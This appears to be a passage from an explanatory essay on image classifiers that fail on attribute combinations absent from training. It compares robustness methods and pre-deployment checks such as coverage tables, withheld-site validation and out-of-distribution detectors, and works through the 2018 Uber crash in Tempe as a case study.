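
CRM's advantage depends on the dataset and the competing method. Logit adjustment, which corrects a classifier's scores for how common each group was in training, reached 75.5% on Waterbirds with a group removed, three points behind CRM. On CelebA it reached 57.4%, far behind CRM. When Mahajan and colleagues added three more attributes to CelebA, CRM's lead over the next best method grew from 14 to 28.9 points.

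CRM also had some poor results that don't show in the averages. On MultiNLI, its worst-group accuracy was 31.0% for the most damaging group removal. On the MetaShift photographs, it scored 74.7% with all groups present, six points below group DRO.

CRM's weakest result is on NICO++, which has 360 groups and is the dataset that most resembles an ordinary photograph collection. The NICO++ training set already lacks some groups, so Mahajan and colleagues only removed the same groups from the validation data. CRM scored 40.3% on the worst group, compared with 36.7% for group DRO and 35.3% for ordinary training. The standard error of CRM's score was 4.3 points, so its lead may be due to chance. The lowest of 360 scores is a severe measure, and average accuracy was about 85% for all the methods, but CRM was still far from solving the problem.

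CRM sacrifices little average accuracy. With a group removed, it averaged 87.1% on Waterbirds, two points below the best method and nine above ordinary training. Its label requirements and assumptions are bigger drawbacks. Every training image needs a label for every attribute. The missing group must be one that, according to the theory, the learner can infer from the others, and the assumption that energies are additive must hold for that group. The developer can't check this last assumption without pictures of the missing group.

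### A comparison of 26 methods

New combinations often occur together with other changes, such as a new camera. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100,000 models to compare 26 methods on single and combined shifts. In five datasets with labelled attributes, they created spurious correlations, made some attribute values rare, and removed others from training. They also used three datasets with naturally occurring shifts: wildlife camera, satellite and tumour images.

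These are the average accuracies for some of the methods, all with ResNet-18. RandAugment and AutoAugment alter the training images, for example by rotating them or changing their colours. PnD is designed to detect and remove spurious correlations without group labels.

| Method | Labelled attributes, from scratch | Labelled attributes, pretrained | Natural shifts, from scratch | Natural shifts, pretrained |
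|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| RandAugment | 71.5% | 85.3% | 51.9% | 68.3% |
| AutoAugment | 69.7% | 85.9% | 52.2% | 70.3% |
| Group DRO | 63.3% | 81.2% | 48.2% | 64.4% |
| IRM | 59.8% | 80.3% | 39.5% | 57.9% |
| PnD | 68.2% | 77.7% | 50.0% | 60.3% |

Pretraining on ImageNet helped most on the datasets with labelled attributes, and altering the images was the best method to combine with it. Jeon and colleagues conclude that these simple techniques generally beat methods designed for robustness. The table supports this for pretrained networks, but on the natural shifts, altering the images didn't help networks trained from scratch.

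Spurious correlations were the hardest single shift, and adding other shifts to them made almost no further difference. Methods that helped with one shift also tended to help with the others. Altering the images raised accuracy even when there was no shift, so this may be partly because it improves classifiers in general.

The comparison is weak evidence about missing combinations because its training data always included 1% of counterexamples to the spurious correlations, so the unusual combinations were rare rather than absent. The scores are also averages over all kinds of shift, not worst-group accuracies, so they don't contradict the large gains that group DRO achieves on the groups it is designed to protect. When Camposampiero and colleagues withheld combinations completely, pretraining ResNet-152 on ImageNet lowered its accuracy on all six datasets. The two studies differ in too many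 ways to tell why their results differ, but a developer can't infer from pretraining's average benefit that it helps with missing combinations.

### When nobody knows the spurious attribute

Developers can label groups by background only if someone suspects that the background matters. If nobody does, they can try to infer the groups from the data. One common method is to train a first model that relies on the shortcut, then give more weight to the images it gets wrong when training a second. On Waterbirds, a model that used only the background would misclassify exactly the birds on unusual backgrounds.

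Other methods infer environments instead of groups. *Conformal Inference for Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) describes environment inference for invariant learning, which divides the training set to make the IRM penalty as large as possible. On Waterbirds, one part might contain birds on their usual backgrounds and the other part the exceptions. Water would then indicate a waterbird in one part and a landbird in the other, so a classifier trained with IRM would not rely on the background.

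These methods depend on exceptions in the training data. If the 56 waterbirds on land are missing, the background model's errors reveal only the landbirds on water. If those are missing too, it makes no errors, and no division of the data can show that the background is unreliable. Even when there are exceptions, the first model may memorise them, so that they don't appear among its errors. Its errors may also be mislabelled images, which would then have more influence on the second model. PnD's advantage may also not carry over to pretrained models. On the datasets with labelled attributes, it was almost six points better than ordinary training when models were trained from scratch, but almost four points worse with pretraining.

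Unlabelled images from the place where the classifier will work can provide some of the missing information. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, propose a method that uses them without group labels:

1. Train one network on all the labelled data and keep its encoder.
2. Draw several random subsets of the labelled data and fit a simple classifier to the embeddings of each. By chance, the subsets contain the hidden groups in different proportions.
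3. Train a final classifier on the unlabelled images, using mixtures of the simple classifiers' predictions as labels. It must do well under the least favourable mixture within set limits, and under small changes to the images' embeddings.

Kim and colleagues report that this method substantially outperformed existing methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and coloured digits, especially when there were few unlabelled images. But the labels still come from the original data. If no subset contains a waterbird on land, every simple classifier may misclassify it as a landbird, and then every mixture of them would too. Mahajan and colleagues suggest combining CRM with methods that infer the attributes, but leave this to future work.

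## How can such failures be found before deployment?

The methods that help most with a missing combination require the developer to know which attributes matter and which combinations are missing. Several checks can provide this information before deployment. The simplest requires only a labelled list of attributes, while others require edited images or data from the place where the classifier will be used.

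### Counting the combinations

The simplest check is a coverage table. The developer lists the attributes, labels each image with its values, counts the images in every combination and marks the empty cells. The table for Waterbirds has four cells, and a missing group appears as a zero. But a table for ten attributes with ten values each would have ten billion cells, nearly all of them empty.

Software testers have the same problem, because a program with many settings has too many combinations to try. As Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker explain in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (2021), a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), most software failures depend on one or two settings, and progressively fewer depend on three or more. Testers therefore check whether every pair of values, or every triple, occurs in at least one test. For sets of t attributes,

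t-way coverage = value combinations that occur in the data / value combinations that are possible.

Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker give an example with four yes-or-no settings. There are six ways to choose two settings, each with four possible pairs of values, for a total of 24 pairs. Their example tests cover 19 of these, or 79%. Ten attributes with ten values each have 4,500 pairs and 120,000 triples, which a computer can easily count.

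Even careful engineers leave some combinations untested. Nearly 7,500 tests for a NASA spacecraft's software did not include every pair. At Bombardier Transportation, engineers' handwritten tests covered an average of 78.6% of pairs and 57% of triples. The draft also gives an example similar to the cow on the beach, in which a driving simulation includes snow under cloudy skies and dry roads in sunshine but never snow in sunshine.

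Tests of critical software usually have to exercise every condition in the code. In *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024) argue that this standard doesn't suit neural networks, where the input is what matters. Input coverage can be measured without access to the code or the network. Chandrasekaran, Lanus and colleagues (2024) survey uses of input coverage throughout the development of machine-learning systems.

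A single test will reveal a combination of settings that always crashes a program, but a classifier may get one cow on a beach right and the next one wrong, so the number of images in each cell matters too. Even if the classifier gets all 20 test images in a cell right, its error rate there could be as high as 14%, since a classifier with that error rate would get 20 in a row right about 5% of the time.

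### Does coverage predict errors?

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed using coverage to compare two datasets. The developer calculates what share of the value combinations in the new data is missing from the training data. If the Waterbirds test set contains all four combinations of bird type and background, but the training set has no waterbirds on land, the share is one in four.

In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) tested whether pairs of attribute values missing from the training data predict errors. They trained a network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They gave each image four attributes: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, how dense the writing is, and its region on a 25-square map made with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and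 reconstructs images. An image counted as uncovered if at least one of its six pairs of values never occurred among the upright digits.

| Rotation | Covered images | Accuracy | Uncovered images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 9,839 | 96% | 161 | 81% |
| 45° | 8,317 | 49% | 1,683 | 18% |
| 90° | 6,848 | 21% | 3,152 | 9% |

Uncovered images, which had at least one pair of attribute values that never occurred together in training, were harder at every angle, so a developer could use them to build a demanding test. But the network's accuracy fell from 99% on new upright digits to 49% on covered images rotated 45 degrees, and about three-quarters of its errors at that angle were on covered images. None of the four attributes recorded rotation, so the table could not show the main change.

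The choice of attributes also determined whether coverage predicted error. In initial experiments without the map, Cody and colleagues found no correlation between the two, because loops and density hardly change when a digit is rotated. They present their results as refuting earlier critics' claim that coverage is unrelated to errors on natural inputs. The results do refute the general claim, but they also show that coverage can fail to predict errors if the developer leaves out one important attribute.

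Counts within the cells don't predict accuracy in a simple way either. *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* (Lanus, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study with several classical learning algorithms, found that uneven data could raise or lower performance, and that adding more data did not always remove the effect.

A coverage table finds missing and rare combinations of the attributes a developer lists. An empty cell shows where to collect data or test the classifier, but the classifier won't necessarily fail there, because it may infer the combination from others. A table with no empty cells shows that all the listed combinations occur in the data, but not that the classifier has learned to recognise them.

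### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. Pedestrians, bicycles and roads at night are all common, but this combination is much less common.

The table below shows how a developer might have looked for the gap. The counts are invented and are not Uber's.

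| Person | At a crossing, day | At a crossing, night | Elsewhere on the road, day | Elsewhere on the road, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 9,000 | 2,500 | 600 | 80 |
| Pushing a bicycle | 150 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Riding a bicycle | 2,000 | 300 | 3,000 | 500 |

All 16 pairs of values occur in this data, so pair coverage is 100%. The data includes people pushing bicycles at night, people pushing bicycles away from crossings, and people away from crossings at night. Only a check of triples reveals that the situation in Tempe, which combined all three features, is missing. Five daytime examples of people pushing bicycles away from crossings would also be too few to rely on.

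The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what happened from the car's records. The system could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. These are the classifications in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
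|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

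The sensors detected the woman in time, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this failure to the system's design, which did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. One would expect the same kind of error if the training data had lacked people pushing bicycles across the road at night, but the crash doesn't prove that the data lacked them.

The wrong labels were dangerous because each time the classification changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. It kept losing the evidence that something was moving across the road, which would have been enough to predict a collision whatever the object was. By a rough calculation, the car needed about 42 metres to stop within the system's braking limits, a distance it covered in 2.1 seconds at about 45 mph, so a correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would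 still have been in time.

When the system detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for a second, a delay Uber had built in to avoid reacting to false alarms. It was also designed not to brake hard if this would make a collision less severe but not prevent it. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two radar systems might have interfered with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the factory system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

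The operator was supposed to take over in an emergency, but she looked down for about five seconds and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB names her distraction by her phone as the probable cause of the crash. It lists as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency, the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

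A coverage table could have prompted Uber to test this scene, but only a test of the whole car could have revealed that the system discarded tracking history and suppressed braking. Extensive driving did not replace either check. Uber's cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times, and operators reported occasionally meeting people crossing away from crosswalks.

After the crash, Uber changed the software and replayed the sensor data. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company said the new version would have classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking with more than four seconds left. Uber reported this result itself, for a scene it already knew about, and the result does not show how the new version would handle other unusual combinations.

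### Withholding a whole site or combination

If the developer knows where each image came from, they can test the classifier on sites absent from training. Unlike ordinary cross-validation, leave-one-domain-out validation withholds all images from one hospital or camera at a time. The developer trains on the rest, tests on the withheld images, and repeats for every site.

The average result estimates how well the training method works at a new site similar to those in the collection. The developer usually trains the final model on all the sites, so it is not exactly the model they tested.

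The precision of the estimate depends mainly on the number of sites. If a classifier would fail at 45% of all hospitals, there is still a 5% chance that it would do well at all five hospitals in a randomly chosen sample. With 20 hospitals, there is the same chance of missing a classifier that would fail at 14% of all hospitals. A million more images from the same five hospitals would not improve these figures. The calculation is optimistic, because hospitals that take part in research are not a random sample and the models trained for each round share most of their data.

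The data from all the sites may also have the same bias. Dockès and colleagues give the example of a 2017 competition to predict lung cancer from scans. The scans all came from smokers without recent medical problems such as pneumonia. Withholding one hospital at a time from such data would not show whether a classifier mistakes other diseases for cancer.

Tan and colleagues test for unfamiliar faults by withholding one kind of fault from training at a time, a method they call stratification-aware cross-validation. Developers train on part of the remaining data and use the rest to check familiar faults. Tan and colleagues chose model settings this way for a power network, a building's chiller and an air-handling unit, and report that it substantially improved the detection of new faults. Camposampiero and colleagues withheld a combination of image attributes to decide when to stop training,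 but did no better than with random validation data. The method may work better when the withheld faults resemble those that occur later.

A developer can withhold combinations in the same way, one at a time or in blocks, but a small dataset may not allow a fair test. Suppose the Waterbirds dataset already lacks waterbirds on land. If the developer also withholds landbirds on water, each kind of bird appears on only one background, so the remaining images don't show whether the label depends on the bird or the background. If they withhold landbirds on land instead, no images of land remain. Both tests are harder than the situation the developer wants to assess. A collection with many animals and backgrounds allows a better test because each animal and each background still appears in several other combinations.

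If a classifier does well on withheld sites or combinations, there is some reason to expect it to do well on others of the same kind. A failure is more informative, because it occurs on real data and a random split would probably have missed it.

### Changing one attribute at a time

A drop in accuracy at a new site could have many causes. To find out whether the background is one of them, a developer can edit test images so that nothing else changes. For a classifier of farm animals, the check might work as follows:

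1. Cut the animals out of their photographs.
2. Paste each one onto a typical background from another photograph of the same kind of animal.
3. Paste the same animal, at the same size and position, onto an unusual background.
4. Compare the classifier's answers for each pair.

Suppose the developer does this with 500 cows, once on a pasture and once on a beach:

| | Right on the beach | Wrong on the beach |
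|---|---|---|
| Right on the pasture | 450 | 35 |
| Wrong on the pasture | 5 | 10 |

The classifier is 97% accurate on the pasture and 91% accurate on the beach. The beach background changed its answer from right to wrong for the 35 cows in the upper right. The ten cows it missed on both backgrounds may be hard to recognise for some other reason.

Both pictures in each pair need the same kind of editing, as in the background experiments by Xiao and colleagues, because editing can itself cause errors.

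Image generators can change attributes that are hard to cut and paste, such as the weather or an animal's pose. But they may also alter something else or draw the wrong object, so someone has to check the images, as Alzahrani and colleagues did.

Edited pairs can show more convincingly than the other checks that a particular attribute causes errors. But they only test the attributes the developer thought to change, and images made by pasting an object onto a new background leave out interactions such as surf hiding a cow's legs. Edited pairs may also test only part of the system. In the Tempe crash, every recorded classification came from radar or from lidar, which measures distance with laser light, so edited camera images alone would not have reproduced the failure.

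If the classifier's answers stay the same, the developer can conclude that this change of background doesn't affect how it classifies these objects. Other changes of background may still affect it, and it may do worse on real photographs.

### Searching for groups of errors

The previous checks all require some idea of which attributes might matter. A developer who has no such idea can look for something in common among the labelled images that the classifier gets wrong.

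Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, automate this search. For each class, their method works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on labelled images that it did not train on, and record which ones it gets wrong.
2. Compute an embedding of each image with CLIP.
3. Fit a straight boundary that separates the images the classifier got right from those it got wrong.
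4. Sort the images by which side of the boundary they are on and how far from it.
5. Find captions whose embeddings point in the same direction as the errors.

The method uses CLIP's embeddings because the classifier's own may be misleading. If the classifier memorised a few training images of older women, for example, it may represent them quite differently from new ones. Jain and colleagues measure how consistent the errors are by checking how well the boundary predicts errors on images not used to fit it.

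One test of the method used a classifier that labels celebrity portraits as "young" or "old". Its training images were chosen so that most of the old people were men and most of the young people were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the dataset but 89% of the images that the method flagged as likely errors. Sorting images by the classifier's own confidence picked out these two groups less consistently. The captions also identified gender as the problem, although the method had no gender labels.

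In a second experiment, one type of object in each of 20 broad classes, such as beavers among aquatic mammals, was rare in the training data. The method's top caption for the errors named the rare type in 80% of the classes, and one of its top two captions did so in 95%.

The researchers had created these problems in a form they could check. The main portrait experiment also used validation images balanced by age and gender, which provided many errors from the hard groups. A random tenth of the Waterbirds training set would contain only five or six waterbirds on land, and a boundary fitted to so few errors could easily reflect chance.

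If a combination is missing from the labelled images, it produces no errors for the method to find. The method may also miss a pattern that CLIP represents poorly or that a straight boundary can't separate. So if it finds no pattern, we can conclude only that the errors in this dataset share no simple feature that CLIP detects.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector scores how unfamiliar each input is. The developer uses familiar images to set a threshold, and the system can refuse to answer or ask a person about any input that scores above it. The detector doesn't need labelled examples of the failures, so it could in theory catch a combination that nobody had anticipated.

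Some detectors flag an image if the classifier gives no label a high probability. This fails if the classifier uses a shortcut. For example, a classifier that relies on the background will give "landbird" a high probability for a waterbird on land, because the background is typical of landbird images, so the detector won't flag the image.

Other detectors flag images whose embeddings are far from those of the training images, but these can fail too. In the earlier example of Waterbirds embeddings, the model misclassified waterbirds on land when it placed them at (1, −1), only 1.4 from landbirds on land at (0, 0). It classified them correctly when it placed them at (4, 0), which is 2 from the nearest training group. A detector with a threshold of 1.5 would therefore accept these images when the model misclassifies them and flag them when it classifies them correctly.

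A detector that checks each attribute separately would accept any new combination of familiar values. For example, it would accept a waterbird on land because "waterbird" and "land" both occur in training.

These examples show how a detector can fail, but not how often real detectors do. Much of the research on detectors concerns unknown classes rather than new combinations of familiar features. To test a detector on such combinations, researchers could withhold some from training, as Camposampiero and colleagues did, and count how many of the classifier's errors on them the detector flags. They would also have to count how many correct answers it flags, because a detector that rejects every unusual picture would be little use.

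A detector can help find inputs that differ greatly from the training data, such as pictures from a broken camera. An image it doesn't flag resembles the training data by the detector's measure, but the classifier may still get it wrong.

### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled data

Before deployment, a developer can often collect images from the place where the classifier will work, even if nobody has time to label them. The developer can estimate the classifier's accuracy on these images by averaging its confidence in its answers. If the average is 90% and the confidence is reliable, about 90% of the answers should be right.

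A classifier's probabilities may be reliable on the training distribution but not elsewhere. A classifier that uses only the background is right 95% of the time on the Waterbirds training set, so its confidence there should be about 95%. On a test set where each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, its confidence would be the same, but its accuracy would be 50%.

Another way is to train two classifiers and measure how often they agree, which can reveal a problem if they learn different rules. But if both use the background, they will agree on every image and be wrong on the same half. Unlabelled images alone can't rule this out, because the images are the same whether the correct label depends on the bird or the background.

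Unlabelled images can still help the developer decide what to label. The developer can train a second classifier to distinguish the new images from the original dataset, as Dockès and colleagues do to estimate weights, and look first at the images it most confidently identifies as new. If these include cows on beaches, labelling a few dozen may be enough to reveal a serious failure.

With labelled images from the new setting, the developer can also investigate why accuracy fell. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide the increase in error into three parts. They first define a shared distribution, which gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both settings. If p(x) and q(x) are the densities of input x in training and in use, the shared density is proportional to

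p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

The three parts are the changes in error at each step from one setting to the other:

- From the training inputs to the shared inputs, with labels as in training. An increase means that hard but familiar inputs have become more common, and reweighting the training data may help.
- From the labels in training to the labels in use, on the shared inputs. An increase means that similar inputs now tend to have different labels, so the developer may need new labels or additional information about each input.
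- From the shared inputs to the inputs in use, with labels as in use. An increase means that the classifier does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training, and the developer should collect more of them.

On Waterbirds, the background-only classifier's error rises from 5% on the training distribution to 50% on the test set. Applying the formula to the four groups gives an error of 12.2% on the shared distribution. The first part of the increase, from the training distribution to the shared one, is therefore 7.2 points. The second part is zero because the labels still mean the same thing, and the third, from the shared distribution to the test set, is 37.8 points. Most of the increase comes from birds on unusual backgrounds, which were rare in training.

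The third part doesn't distinguish rare inputs from absent ones, so the developer would still need a coverage table to find out whether the training data included any waterbirds on land. Cai and colleagues also assume that the developer has enough labelled data from the new setting to measure the drop. For many systems, getting that data means running a trial there in which people check the classifier's answers before anyone acts on them.
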